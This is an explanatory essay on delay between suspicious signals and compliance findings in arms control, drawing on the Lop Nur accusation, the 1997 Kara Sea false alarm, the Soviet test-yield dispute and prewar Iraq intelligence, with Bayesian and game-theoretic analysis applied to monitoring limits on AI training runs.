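# From Suspicious Signal to Compliance Finding: Delay in Arms Control and in Monitoring AI Training

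## The steps between a suspicious signal and a compliance finding

In arms control agreements, states promise to limit, destroy or forgo certain weapons or military activities. They monitor one another with satellites, seismic stations, data exchanges and, under some treaties, inspectors. When a state sees something suspicious, its analysts have to rule out innocent causes, its lawyers have to work out exactly what the agreement requires, and a political leader then has to decide whether to accuse the other state of a violation. In past disputes this has taken anywhere from weeks to more than a decade. An agreement limiting the training of AI models would need the same process, probably in far less time.

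An *anomaly* is an observation that does not fit the conduct expected of a compliant party, whatever its cause. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article on how arms control bodies handle evidence, distinguishes monitoring from verification. *Monitoring* is gathering data relevant to an obligation in an agreement, as a seismometer can do for a test ban. *Verification* is the political-level judgment of whether a party is complying, which only a government or a body of governments can make. Verification ends in a *compliance finding*, a formal statement by a government or international body that a party has or has not met an obligation.

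### Who makes each judgment

Intelligence agencies do much of the monitoring, largely by *national technical means*, a state's own remote systems such as satellites and seismic stations. In the United States, they supply the facts and other departments handle the later steps. According to the State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), the State Department leads on policy and legal questions, drawing on intelligence and on its contacts with other governments, while the Defense Department runs review groups that check the American military's own compliance.

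The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow also set up joint commissions, which have no power to issue rulings. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that each state analyses the data for itself and takes its complaint to the commission, where the two sides look for an explanation or a technical fix. Inspectors have even less authority. According to Ifft, they may report an "ambiguity" but never a "violation", partly to keep visits calm and partly because a judgment may depend on information that nobody on the site has.

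Treaties with many members usually assign monitoring to an international secretariat. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a study by an international expert group for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), points out that the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties forbid their technical organisations to draw conclusions from the data they analyse. Member states draw the conclusions, through an executive council or a conference of all parties. For nuclear safeguards, the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does so, and it must refer non-compliance to the UN Security Council. The group found no arms control treaty that lets a party take a dispute to an independent court and obliges the accused to accept the ruling.

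### Seven steps, and one case that went through them

The process from suspicion to answer has seven steps: first signal, triage, corroboration, allowance for deception, legal interpretation, political decision and response. The steps overlap, and governments sometimes act before finishing them, but each can cause delay on its own. A recent American accusation against China involves all seven.

The first signal was two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, which the monitoring network of the test ban treaty's organisation recorded at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026) confirmed them almost six years later. Triage means deciding which signals deserve a closer look, and these would hardly have qualified by size alone, because both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify explosions. They deserved attention because they came from the region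 of Lop Nur, China's former nuclear test site.

Corroboration is the search for independent evidence. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the area. The signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, which can point to an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single good station, and NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

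The next step is to consider whether the other side is hiding something (*denial*) or planting false indications (*deception*). Washington alleges that China muffled the blast by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Liang cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study in which decoupling reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and an estimated 20 to 40 in rock. By the estimate for rock, a 400-tonne explosion would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a well-hidden test and a small earthquake would both produce a faint signal.

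Legal interpretation determines whether the conduct, if it happened, broke an obligation. The test ban treaty covers every nuclear explosion, however small, but it is not in force, and China has signed but not ratified it. The charge therefore concerns China's duties as a signatory. The mechanisms that the CTBTO says could address smaller explosions or disputed claims might settle the charge, but they are unavailable while the treaty is not in force.

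The political decision came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, made the accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. An August 2019 compliance report had raised only "concerns" about earlier Chinese activity. DiNanno brought up the Chinese tests immediately after referring to President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would resume nuclear testing. China called the charge a pretext. The timing gives outsiders a reason to ask why the finding came when it did, though it is not evidence against the seismology. The response came on 23 February, when a US official returned to Geneva with declassified details and urged other countries to press China and Russia on disarmament, according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

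### Where the time goes

*Detection latency* is the time from the start of a violation until the other parties know enough about it to act. It has two parts and excludes the time needed to respond.

| Interval | Runs from | Runs to | The Lop Nur accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first signal | start of the violation | first anomaly | minutes, on 22 June 2020 |
| Finding delay | first anomaly | compliance finding | about five years and seven months, to 6 February 2026 |
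| Response time | compliance finding | the answer takes effect | open-ended |

If the accusation is right, almost all of the delay came after the sensors picked up the signal. The delay is measured from the explosion because the ban doesn't cover preparations. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that it is unclear when American officials reached their present view, and that the April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such testing. That report has secret annexes, so the American government may have reached its view well before announcing it. Five years and seven months is therefore how long the public waited for the accusation, and an upper limit on how long the government took to reach its view.

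Whether a delay of that size matters depends on the *response window*, the time in which an answer can still undo the advantage that the violation brings. The requirement is simple to state:

time to first signal + finding delay + response time ≤ response window

Negotiators have worked with a version of this since the 1970s. Podvig and Woolf write that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to detect militarily significant violations early enough to offset them, and accepted that smaller ones might go undetected for a while. The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a magazine for American diplomats, includes the same condition among its tests of an "effectively verifiable" agreement: the remedies must be able to reverse the damage promptly. For much of the Cold War, the two countries probably had plenty of time to detect and offset a violation, because both arsenals were so large, and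 treaty limits so close to what each side had planned anyway, that a modest violation would have had little military use.

### No fixed standard of proof

Arms control has no court, and it has never settled on a threshold for finding a violation like the one criminal courts have for conviction. American practice has instead been to vary the wording of each finding according to how certain it is. The classic example is President Reagan's January 1984 report on Soviet compliance, in the summary kept by the Reagan Library (1984). It charged the Soviet Union outright with violating the ban on biological weapons, but said that a radar near Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" violated the treaty on missile defences. It described a new missile and the suspected deployment of an older one, the SS-16, as "probable" violations, and a number of underground nuclear tests as a "likely" violation of the 150-kiloton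 limit on explosive yield.

The summary attaches no number to any of these words. In the SS-16 and nuclear test cases, it says that the evidence was ambiguous and that the government could not reach a definitive conclusion, yet it labels one finding "probable" and the other "likely".

The grades also did not track the truth especially well, judging by what GCSP reported in 2007. The Soviet Union later admitted the radar violation. But the "likely" breach of the test limit rested on yields that the Americans had largely overestimated, because the rock deep beneath Nevada, where they had calibrated their methods, absorbs more seismic energy than the rock under the Soviet site. The unqualified charge about biological weapons was partly right. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a forbidden programme, but no one found convincing proof for the accompanying claim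 that Soviet-supplied toxins had killed people in South-East Asia, and some scientists attributed the "yellow rain" to bees.

Some of the doubt is legal. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists six kinds of situations that people call violations. They range from deliberate cheating for military gain, through negligence and disputes over vague treaty language, to cases in which nothing happened and the accuser misread the data. A word like "probable" can leave unclear whether the doubt concerns the facts or the meaning of the treaty.

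Graded language also invites lobbying to change the grade. *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, written by a US senator, asked the White House to upgrade one set of Soviet activities from "highly probable" violations to unqualified ones. *Annual Compliance Report* (Spring and Dodge, 2012), from the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, criticized the year's compliance report as "an exercise in ambiguity".

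The 2025 report uses a simpler scheme. A "violation" is conduct that the United States has determined is contrary to an obligation. A "compliance concern" means there is reason to believe a state may not have complied, but factual or legal uncertainty has prevented a determination. A concern can stay open for a very long time. The report does not find that Burma violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but it lists a continuing concern about a lack of openness over past nuclear work and cites the 2011 and 2012 editions for details.

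Officials speaking outside the report don't have to use its categories. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests". Seventeen days later, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw called the 2020 event "a probable explosion", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

### How the American report comes together

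The drafting bureau at the State Department starts by reviewing all the available intelligence. According to The Foreign Service Journal, it then states the issue, lists the relevant treaty obligations, and compares the suspect conduct with them. If the data or the obligation are unclear, the bureau adds a caveat to the finding. The Director of National Intelligence must then concur in the report, which amounts to a veto. The heads of the Defense and Energy Departments and the country's most senior military officer only have to be consulted.

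The law requires the report by 15 April each year, according to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, a summary of the statute. Each edition mainly covers the previous calendar year, so an event in early January may not be reported for more than fifteen months, even if every office is on time. Offices have not always been on time. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) found the report "woefully behind schedule". Three bureaus with overlapping duties disputed which of them had the lead, sent competing memos to their superiors and disagreed about what treaties meant, and none of the time this took was spent learning more about the suspected states.

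Still, the United States at least has a schedule for assessing compliance. According to the 2009 Foreign Service Journal article, no other country was known to formally assess its treaty partners' compliance, and the United States probably would not do so if Congress did not insist.

### False findings and missed violations

The process can produce a false finding, when a *false alarm* (an anomaly flagged as a possible violation that has an innocent cause) survives every check, or it can miss a violation. Ifft recalls Cold War accusers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites, and governments that felt pushed to announce a conclusion before anyone had analysed the data. By the time of that article, Ifft thought the problem had reversed into a reluctance to face inconvenient cases at all.

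With a given body of evidence, a government can make fewer false findings only by demanding stronger proof, and it will then miss more violations. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but it usually takes time to gather. In August 1997 a small seismic event near Russia's Arctic test site raised fears of a secret nuclear explosion. The United States consulted Russia, further data came in, and the event proved to be an earthquake. The best-known case of a government not waiting for better evidence is the United States' mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

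But time spent gathering evidence leaves less time to respond. A government that proves a violation too late to respond has, for practical purposes, missed it. Anthrax killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and thirteen years passed before Yeltsin confirmed that the source was a weapons plant. Waiting does not always produce an answer, either. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash over the ocean south of Africa that might have been a nuclear test, and after decades of work scientists still have not agreed on an explanation.

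The trade-off between certainty and speed gets harsher as the time for an effective response shrinks, which makes it a pressing problem for an agreement on AI training. A radar takes years to build and then stays where it is, so a state that needs five years to prove its case can still demand demolition. A *covert training run*, in which a party trains an AI model above an agreed limit and hides it from the other parties, might last a few months. It produces a file that its owners can copy in hours and keep anywhere. Once copies exist, shutting down the data centre no longer removes the model, and a finding that took as long as the Lop Nur accusation would come many generations of models too late.

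## Deciding which signals to investigate

Monitoring systems record far more events than anyone can study closely, and nearly all of them are innocent. Seismic stations pick up earthquakes, mine collapses and quarry blasts every day. A secret nuclear test would be one event among thousands, so analysts begin by discarding events that are clearly something else. In a 1988 report on test ban monitoring, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment called this "winnowing". Analysts could classify over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes because they were too deep, or in the wrong place, for a nuclear explosion. For the rest, they compared compressional with shear waves, as NORSAR did for the Lop Nur event. Earthquakes produce strong shear waves because two blocks of rock slip past each other, whereas an explosion pushes outward equally in all directions.

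Quarry blasts are harder to dismiss, because they are explosions too. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, describe a worry from the early 1990s that such blasts would overwhelm any test ban monitoring. Industry uses about five million tons of explosive a year. If every blast shook the ground as efficiently as a buried nuclear device, stations would record several an hour in the magnitude range of a muffled 5-kiloton test. The actual number of detectable blasts was about a hundred times smaller than predicted, largely because mining companies fire their charges in sequence and in ways that send little energy into the ground. Researchers had to count the blasts to learn this, because the tonnage figures could not have shown it.

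### The arithmetic of false alarms

When violations are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network records 1,000 seismic events a year, and a state sets off one secret nuclear explosion every two years. An automatic test flags 90 percent of explosions and only 1 percent of innocent events. Over two years, the test will flag about 20 of the roughly 2,000 innocent events, and it has a 90 percent chance of flagging the one explosion. So only about 4 percent of flagged events are explosions.

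Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer in one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The base rate gives odds of 1 to 2,000 before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 2,000, or about 1 to 22, after the evidence.

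A second check that also catches 90 percent of explosions but flags 5 percent of innocent events has a likelihood ratio of 18, which would raise the odds to about 18 to 22, a probability of 45 percent. A third check of the same quality would raise the probability to about 94 percent. But each check misses one explosion in ten, so all three would flag only 73 percent of real explosions. Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the checks fail for different reasons. If two methods both misjudge the same rock, their agreement adds almost no evidence. The same reasoning would apply to alarms from sensors in data centres, though nobody yet has a base rate for those.

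Whether a 4 percent chance deserves an analyst's time depends on how bad each mistake would be. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill 1991) sets out the standard rule for deciding whether to accuse, which is to weight each outcome by its probability and pick the action with the better average. Applied to triage at odds of 1 to 22, the rule justifies a closer look if missing an explosion would be more than 22 times as bad as a wasted investigation. Another satellite pass easily meets that test. A false public accusation can be nearly as bad as a missed violation, and then the evidence has to make a violation about as likely as not, so a flag that justifies an investigation can fall far short of justifying a finding.

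O'Neill describes a test's quality with a curve showing, for each possible threshold, the share of violations it would catch and the share of innocent events it would flag. The test determines the curve, but which threshold to choose depends on the user's expectations and values. A single figure such as "90 percent probability of detection" is inadequate because an analyst could catch every violation by flagging every event. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) also treats the choice of threshold in a seismic test as part of designing the verification system.

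### Why a better system can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration asked for verification that would keep ambiguous situations to a minimum. O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal. A better monitoring system, O'Neill argued, can leave a government less sure what to believe when an alarm sounds, and the government can still be right to prefer it. The argument rests on a game with these premises:

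- One government, the Observer, watches the other, the Inspectee. Only the Inspectee can cheat.
- Each makes a yes-or-no choice. There are no partial violations and no hedged accusations.
- The Observer's best outcome is a treaty that the Inspectee keeps and nobody disputes, worth 1. Its worst is a violation it lets pass, worth −1. An accusation ends the agreement and is worth 0, whether it is true or false.
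- The Inspectee's best outcome is cheating without being accused, and its worst is cheating and being accused, worth −1. Complying is worth 0.
- The Observer does not know how tempted the Inspectee is. The gain from successful cheating may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
- Both sides know everything else, including the quality of the test, and each chooses its best reply to the other's strategy. The Observer cannot commit itself in advance to accusing on evidence that it will not believe.

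O'Neill then solves the game for a poor test and a better one.

| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations flagged | 30% | 76% |
| Share of innocent cases flagged | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of cheating, before any evidence | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating, after a flag | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating, after no flag | 50% | 3% |
| Average value to the Observer | 0.73 | 0.89 |

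With the original test, a cheater faces a 32 percent chance of an accusation, and cheating is worthwhile for any Inspectee whose gain would exceed 0.47. The improved test raises the chance of an accusation to 47 percent and the threshold to 0.88, so far fewer Inspectees cheat. A flag from the improved test is much stronger evidence (its likelihood ratio is 7.6, against 1.5), but the base rate of cheating is so much lower that the Observer ends up less certain that a flagged Inspectee cheated.

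The result depends entirely on deterrence. If the Observer improved its test in secret, the Inspectee would have no reason to change its behaviour. The chance of cheating would then stay at 53 percent, and a flag from the improved test would raise it to 90 percent.

The paradox also depends on the size of the penalty. O'Neill sets the penalty for getting caught equal to the largest possible gain from cheating. If the penalty is a tenth of that, the same equations give a 68 percent chance of cheating under the improved test, and a flag then leaves the Observer 94 percent sure that cheating occurred. The paradox disappears once the penalty falls below about a quarter of the largest possible gain. The exact 50 percent in the table also depends on the chosen values. The Observer accuses on only some flags from the improved test, which makes sense only if accusing and staying silent are equally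 good. With these values, they are equally good when the Observer thinks cheating is 50 percent likely.

O'Neill's model shows that a government can't judge a monitoring system by how certain it feels after an alarm, but not that better monitoring usually creates doubt. Analysts who get better instruments should reconsider the base rate of cheating as well, provided that the other side knows about the instruments and has something to lose. The same applies to anything else that makes cheating harder. In the model, the rough seas beneath the 1979 flash would be a reason to demand more evidence of a nuclear test.

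### The Kara Sea event of August 1997

The 1997 false alarm near Russia's Arctic test site began on 16 August with a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 off the islands of Novaya Zemlya. According to RFE/RL, CIA analysts initially told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Russia appeared to be conducting weapons-related experiments at the site then, and natural tremors in the area seemed to be very rare. Ringdal (1997), in an analysis for NORSAR, counted only one confirmed earlier earthquake near the islands, in 1986.

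The event's location should have settled the matter quickly. A prototype data centre in Virginia for the test ban treaty located the event automatically about an hour after it happened, even though the nearest station in its network, in northern Norway, was out of service that day. Experts at the centre reviewed the result within days. Richards and Kim (1997) explain that the area within any reasonable margin of error lay entirely in the Kara Sea, where the water is around 400 metres deep. A nuclear test there would have needed a vast drilling operation, and nobody had seen one.

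Waveforms from a station in northern Finland provided a separate check. The compressional waves were weak relative to the shear waves, as in an earthquake. The two also arrived about eight seconds further apart than they would have from an explosion at the test site, which by itself ruled that site out. A smaller tremor followed nearby about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, while any aftershocks of a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect.

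The government took much longer. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) reports that officials at first disagreed about both where the event had happened and what it was. The Washington Times made the suspicion public on 28 August. That month, the Arms Control Association reported that the administration had confirmed a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" and had asked Russia to explain. Russia's atomic energy minister called it an ordinary earthquake. A ministry spokesman told the environmental group Bellona (1997) that the work at the test site was legal and unrelated to the tremor. Both statements fit what investigators later found, but Russia would probably have said the same if it had tested a weapon.

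According to Nilsen (1997), a classified US Air Force study had also concluded by mid-September that the event was most likely a small earthquake. Yet officials were still calling it "unresolved" in late September. The Pentagon had given the data centre's director permission to present the centre's analysis at a research symposium, but the director later lost that permission. A Washington Post article of 20 October, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reported that some officials and independent scientists blamed the delay partly on lingering distrust of Russia and reluctance to admit a mistake.

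The matter ended on 4 November, when the CIA published the conclusions of an outside panel. The panel found that the event was not nuclear and was "almost certainly" unconnected with the activity at the test site. It would not say from the seismic data whether the event was an earthquake or some other explosion, although the Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group, found a strong consensus for an earthquake among specialists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada. The decisive evidence had been available for nearly all of the 80 days since the tremor.

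The analysts' first mistake seems to have been treating two simultaneous events as one. Activity at the test site was a fair reason to think a test more likely. But an explosion there would almost never produce signals that placed the source in open sea more than 100 kilometres away, and that evidence should have far outweighed the coincidence in timing. The next case may be harder. Richards and Kim note that on 12 September 1997, a magnitude 4 earthquake struck directly beneath the American test site in Nevada, so its location would not have helped clear the United States.

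### The dispute over Soviet yields

Reagan's charge of a "likely" violation concerned the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. The dispute was about how large the Soviet explosions were, since nobody doubted that they were nuclear. Differences between the rock in Nevada and the rock at the Soviet site distorted the size estimate for every Soviet test.

Seismologists estimated a yield in two steps. They averaged measurements of the compressional waves from many stations into a magnitude, and then converted the magnitude into kilotons with a curve based on explosions of known size. The American curve came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, both above hot rock. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on colder rock. Khalturin and colleagues give published curves for both places, with the yield Y in kilotons:

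Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

A Soviet test at the legal limit has log Y = 2.18, and so a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log Y = 2.67, or about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. Another Nevada curve, in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 370 kilotons. The government's constants were secret, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) reports early official estimates as high as 400 kilotons. By the first Nevada curve, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would have looked illegal.

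In 1965, the United States set off an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. American officials therefore had evidence that the formula could overestimate tests elsewhere. Even so, when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting. The panel recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test.

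At 150 kilotons, the two curves above differ by 0.40 of a magnitude unit. If analysts correct for only half of that difference, a legal 150-kiloton test still looks like one of about 265 kilotons. The Federation's report describes official corrections of 20 and later 30 "percent", against the 35 to 45 that many seismologists favoured. These figures are probably hundredths of a magnitude unit. With a correction of 0.30, a 150-kiloton test would still look like one of 200 kilotons. Using the "30 percent" correction, a Pentagon research agency counted nine Soviet tests above the limit between 1976 and 1981, with most estimated at below 200 kilotons and one at just over 300. The remaining bias and ordinary measurement scatter could together account for all nine.

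A government may reasonably fear missing a violation more than raising a false alarm, but the panel should have left that caution to the choice of threshold, where political leaders could have seen it and argued about it. Instead, the panel built it into the yield estimates, so officials received numbers that looked like plain measurements but were deliberately too high. The estimate for each new test repeated the same error, so additional apparent violations added much less evidence than they seemed to.

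Seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface provided an independent check, because they are much less sensitive to the hot rock under Nevada. When the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden recalculated the yields from surface waves and corrected body waves, they found no test above the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglect of geology for "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating". Critics of the Soviet Union countered with a Defense Department chart on which the largest explosions seemed to double in size between 1978 and 1979. They suspected that Moscow had learned of the new American formula and raised its yields to take advantage. Sykes and Evernden's fuller data showed a gradual rise over three years, which they attributed to Soviet caution about shaking a nearby city.

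Even perfect calibration would have left random scatter in the yield estimates. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. It found about as many American tests above that limit when analysts applied the same methods to them. This pattern would be expected if both countries were testing up to the limit and obeying it. In 1988, an on-site instrument that the United States preferred to seismology put an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, and the State Department said the test complied with the treaty.

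Officials sometimes treated scatter in the measurements as evidence of cheating. In June 1988, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Under Bayes' rule this is a mistake, because a measurement too vague to separate compliance from cheating has a likelihood ratio near 1 and so barely changes the odds.

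The government kept alleging "likely" violations until February 1990, when it said only, in its annual compliance report, that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That was thirteen years after the panel accepted the need for a correction and almost twenty-five after Longshot. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, believe that its opponents deliberately prolonged the uncertainty. The ratification process also delayed a solution. Once ratified, the treaty would require each side to hand over the yields of two calibration explosions for each distinct testing area, which would have removed most of the error. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and the two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

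## Corroborating a suspicion: the case of Iraq's weapons

After a signal passes triage, analysts have to corroborate it. New evidence corroborates a suspicion only if it is independent of the evidence they already have, if it could have contradicted the suspicion, and if they know how far to trust its source. Agreement among reports is therefore not enough on its own. American assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion met none of these conditions. The errors led to several official inquiries, so an unusual amount of the detail is public.

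### Five reports or one

Suppose analysts put the chance that a state has a secret weapons programme at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Five reports then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, and the odds rise to 256 to 1, or more than 99 percent. If all five repeat one person's story, only the first adds evidence, and the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Two independent sources would give 80 percent, and three would give 94 percent. An analyst who doesn't know where the reports came from can't tell which of these figures is right.

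Doubt about a source also limits how much that source's reports can prove. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that an informant is a fabricator, who would describe a weapons programme whether or not it existed, while an honest informant would describe one if and only if it existed. Analysts are then certain to hear the story if the programme exists and have a 25 percent chance of hearing it if it does not, so the story's likelihood ratio is 4. A hundred more reports from the same informant can't raise that ratio, because a fabricator could produce them too. Analysts can raise it only by learning more about the informant.

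A check must also be able to weaken the suspicion it tests. If finding a weapons plant at a suspected site would make it more likely that a programme exists, finding nothing there must make it less likely, at least slightly. When analysts treat an empty site as proof of skilful hiding, the search is worthless as evidence because they would have believed in the programme either way.

### The underestimate of 1991

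In November 1990, American agencies expected Iraq to have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing many ways to enrich uranium and was much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had thought. They had also estimated that Iraq had up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamil defected in August 1995, Iraq declared that the true figure was 30,165 litres. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a presidential inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, traces much of what followed to these two surprises.

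The agencies concluded that a lack of evidence meant little in Iraq, which had been true in 1990. But soon after the war, Iraq had secretly destroyed its chemical and biological stocks with no inspectors present, and it then kept hiding its past work and some remaining facilities. This concealment looked much the same as that of a state that still had the weapons.

Until 1998 the agencies relied heavily on United Nations inspectors for information about Iraq. When the inspectors left that year, analysts expected Saddam to use their absence to restart his weapons programmes, and began looking for signs that he had. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a nuclear weapon.

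### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, intelligence reports indicated that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of high-strength aluminium. US agencies obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. CIA analysts decided that the tubes were meant to be rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed and need strong, light rotors. Analysts at the Energy Department, the US government's main source of nuclear expertise, thought that Iraq wanted the tubes for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, the Nasser 81.

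The Energy Department had the better evidence. The tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as those in the Nasser 81, which Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996. They were too narrow for centrifuge rotors and, in the department's view, too thick. A centrifuge built with them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the enriching capacity of Iraq's prototype from before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year.

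CIA officials told policymakers that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges. That was true, but the strength of the evidence depended on how much more likely Iraq was to order these particular tubes if it was building centrifuges than if it was building rockets. A rocket engineer would want exactly those dimensions, while a centrifuge engineer would have specified them only by an odd coincidence or to disguise the tubes' purpose. The CIA came to favour disguise, and described Iraq's talk of rockets as a "cover story". On that reading, Iraq's denial was further evidence against it.

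The CIA also drew confidence from what looked like independent confirmation by the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, even though the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In early September 2002, a CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA rejected the proposal because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The check would probably have taken a few weeks at most.

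The Energy Department then weakened its dissent. Its analysts rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, citing other purchases and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. The CIA relied on the tubes and gave the Niger reports little weight. Each agency therefore supported the shared conclusion with evidence that the other doubted, and readers who learned only that "most agencies" agreed would not have known about this disagreement. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the conclusion.

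The three Niger reports were not independent either. They came from one foreign intelligence service and rested on forged documents. One document described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome received copies on 9 October 2002, and State Department analysts voiced doubts that month. CIA analysts did not examine the documents closely until early 2003, around when the IAEA received them and immediately identified them as forgeries.

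### Curveball

The case that Iraq had biological weapons depended almost entirely on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him. The Pentagon's service considered itself only a "conduit" and did not try to check his reliability.

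Three other people supplied one report each that seemed to support him. One later recanted. Another had links to an Iraqi exile group, and the Pentagon's service declared him a fabricator in May 2002. But it did not withdraw his report, and within two months analysts were using it again.

The volume of Curveball's reporting helped to mislead people. If each report had been nearly worthless, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, anyone who treated a hundred of them as independent would have multiplied the odds by almost 14,000. No analyst did that calculation, but the WMD Commission thought that the president's daily briefings had a similar effect, because repeated reports on one topic gave an impression of confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

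CIA analysts tested Curveball's story and found it detailed and technically sound. Contractors reproduced his design and found that it worked, and other intelligence confirmed that certain buildings were where he said they were. An engineer who had worked at those sites could have passed all of these tests without ever seeing a weapons plant. A CIA operations officer made this point at a heated meeting on 19 December 2002 and lost the argument. Curveball failed the one test that could have caught such an engineer lying, because satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile plants supposedly used. Two foreign services had pointed out the wall in 2001, but CIA analysts set this evidence aside, speculating that the wall was a temporary structure put up to fool satellites.

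Warnings about the man himself also had no effect. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it still thought much of his reporting was true. According to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling him said much the same over lunch that autumn. Secretary of State Colin Powell had heard none of these doubts when he described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

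Fairly ordinary enquiries eventually exposed him. His former supervisors in Iraq said that he had lost his job in 1995, when the secret project was supposed to have begun. Travel records showed that he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed twelve workers. CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than four years after the first one.

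### The estimate of October 2002

By September 2002, nobody had combined this material into a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgment. Officials then produced one within 22 days of a request, when three to six months was typical, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September. Officials circulated a draft on 23 September, discussed it at a one-day meeting on 25 September, and approved and printed the final text on 1 October. They did not send the draft to outside experts, and the committee that normally advised on nuclear questions never met to discuss the tubes.

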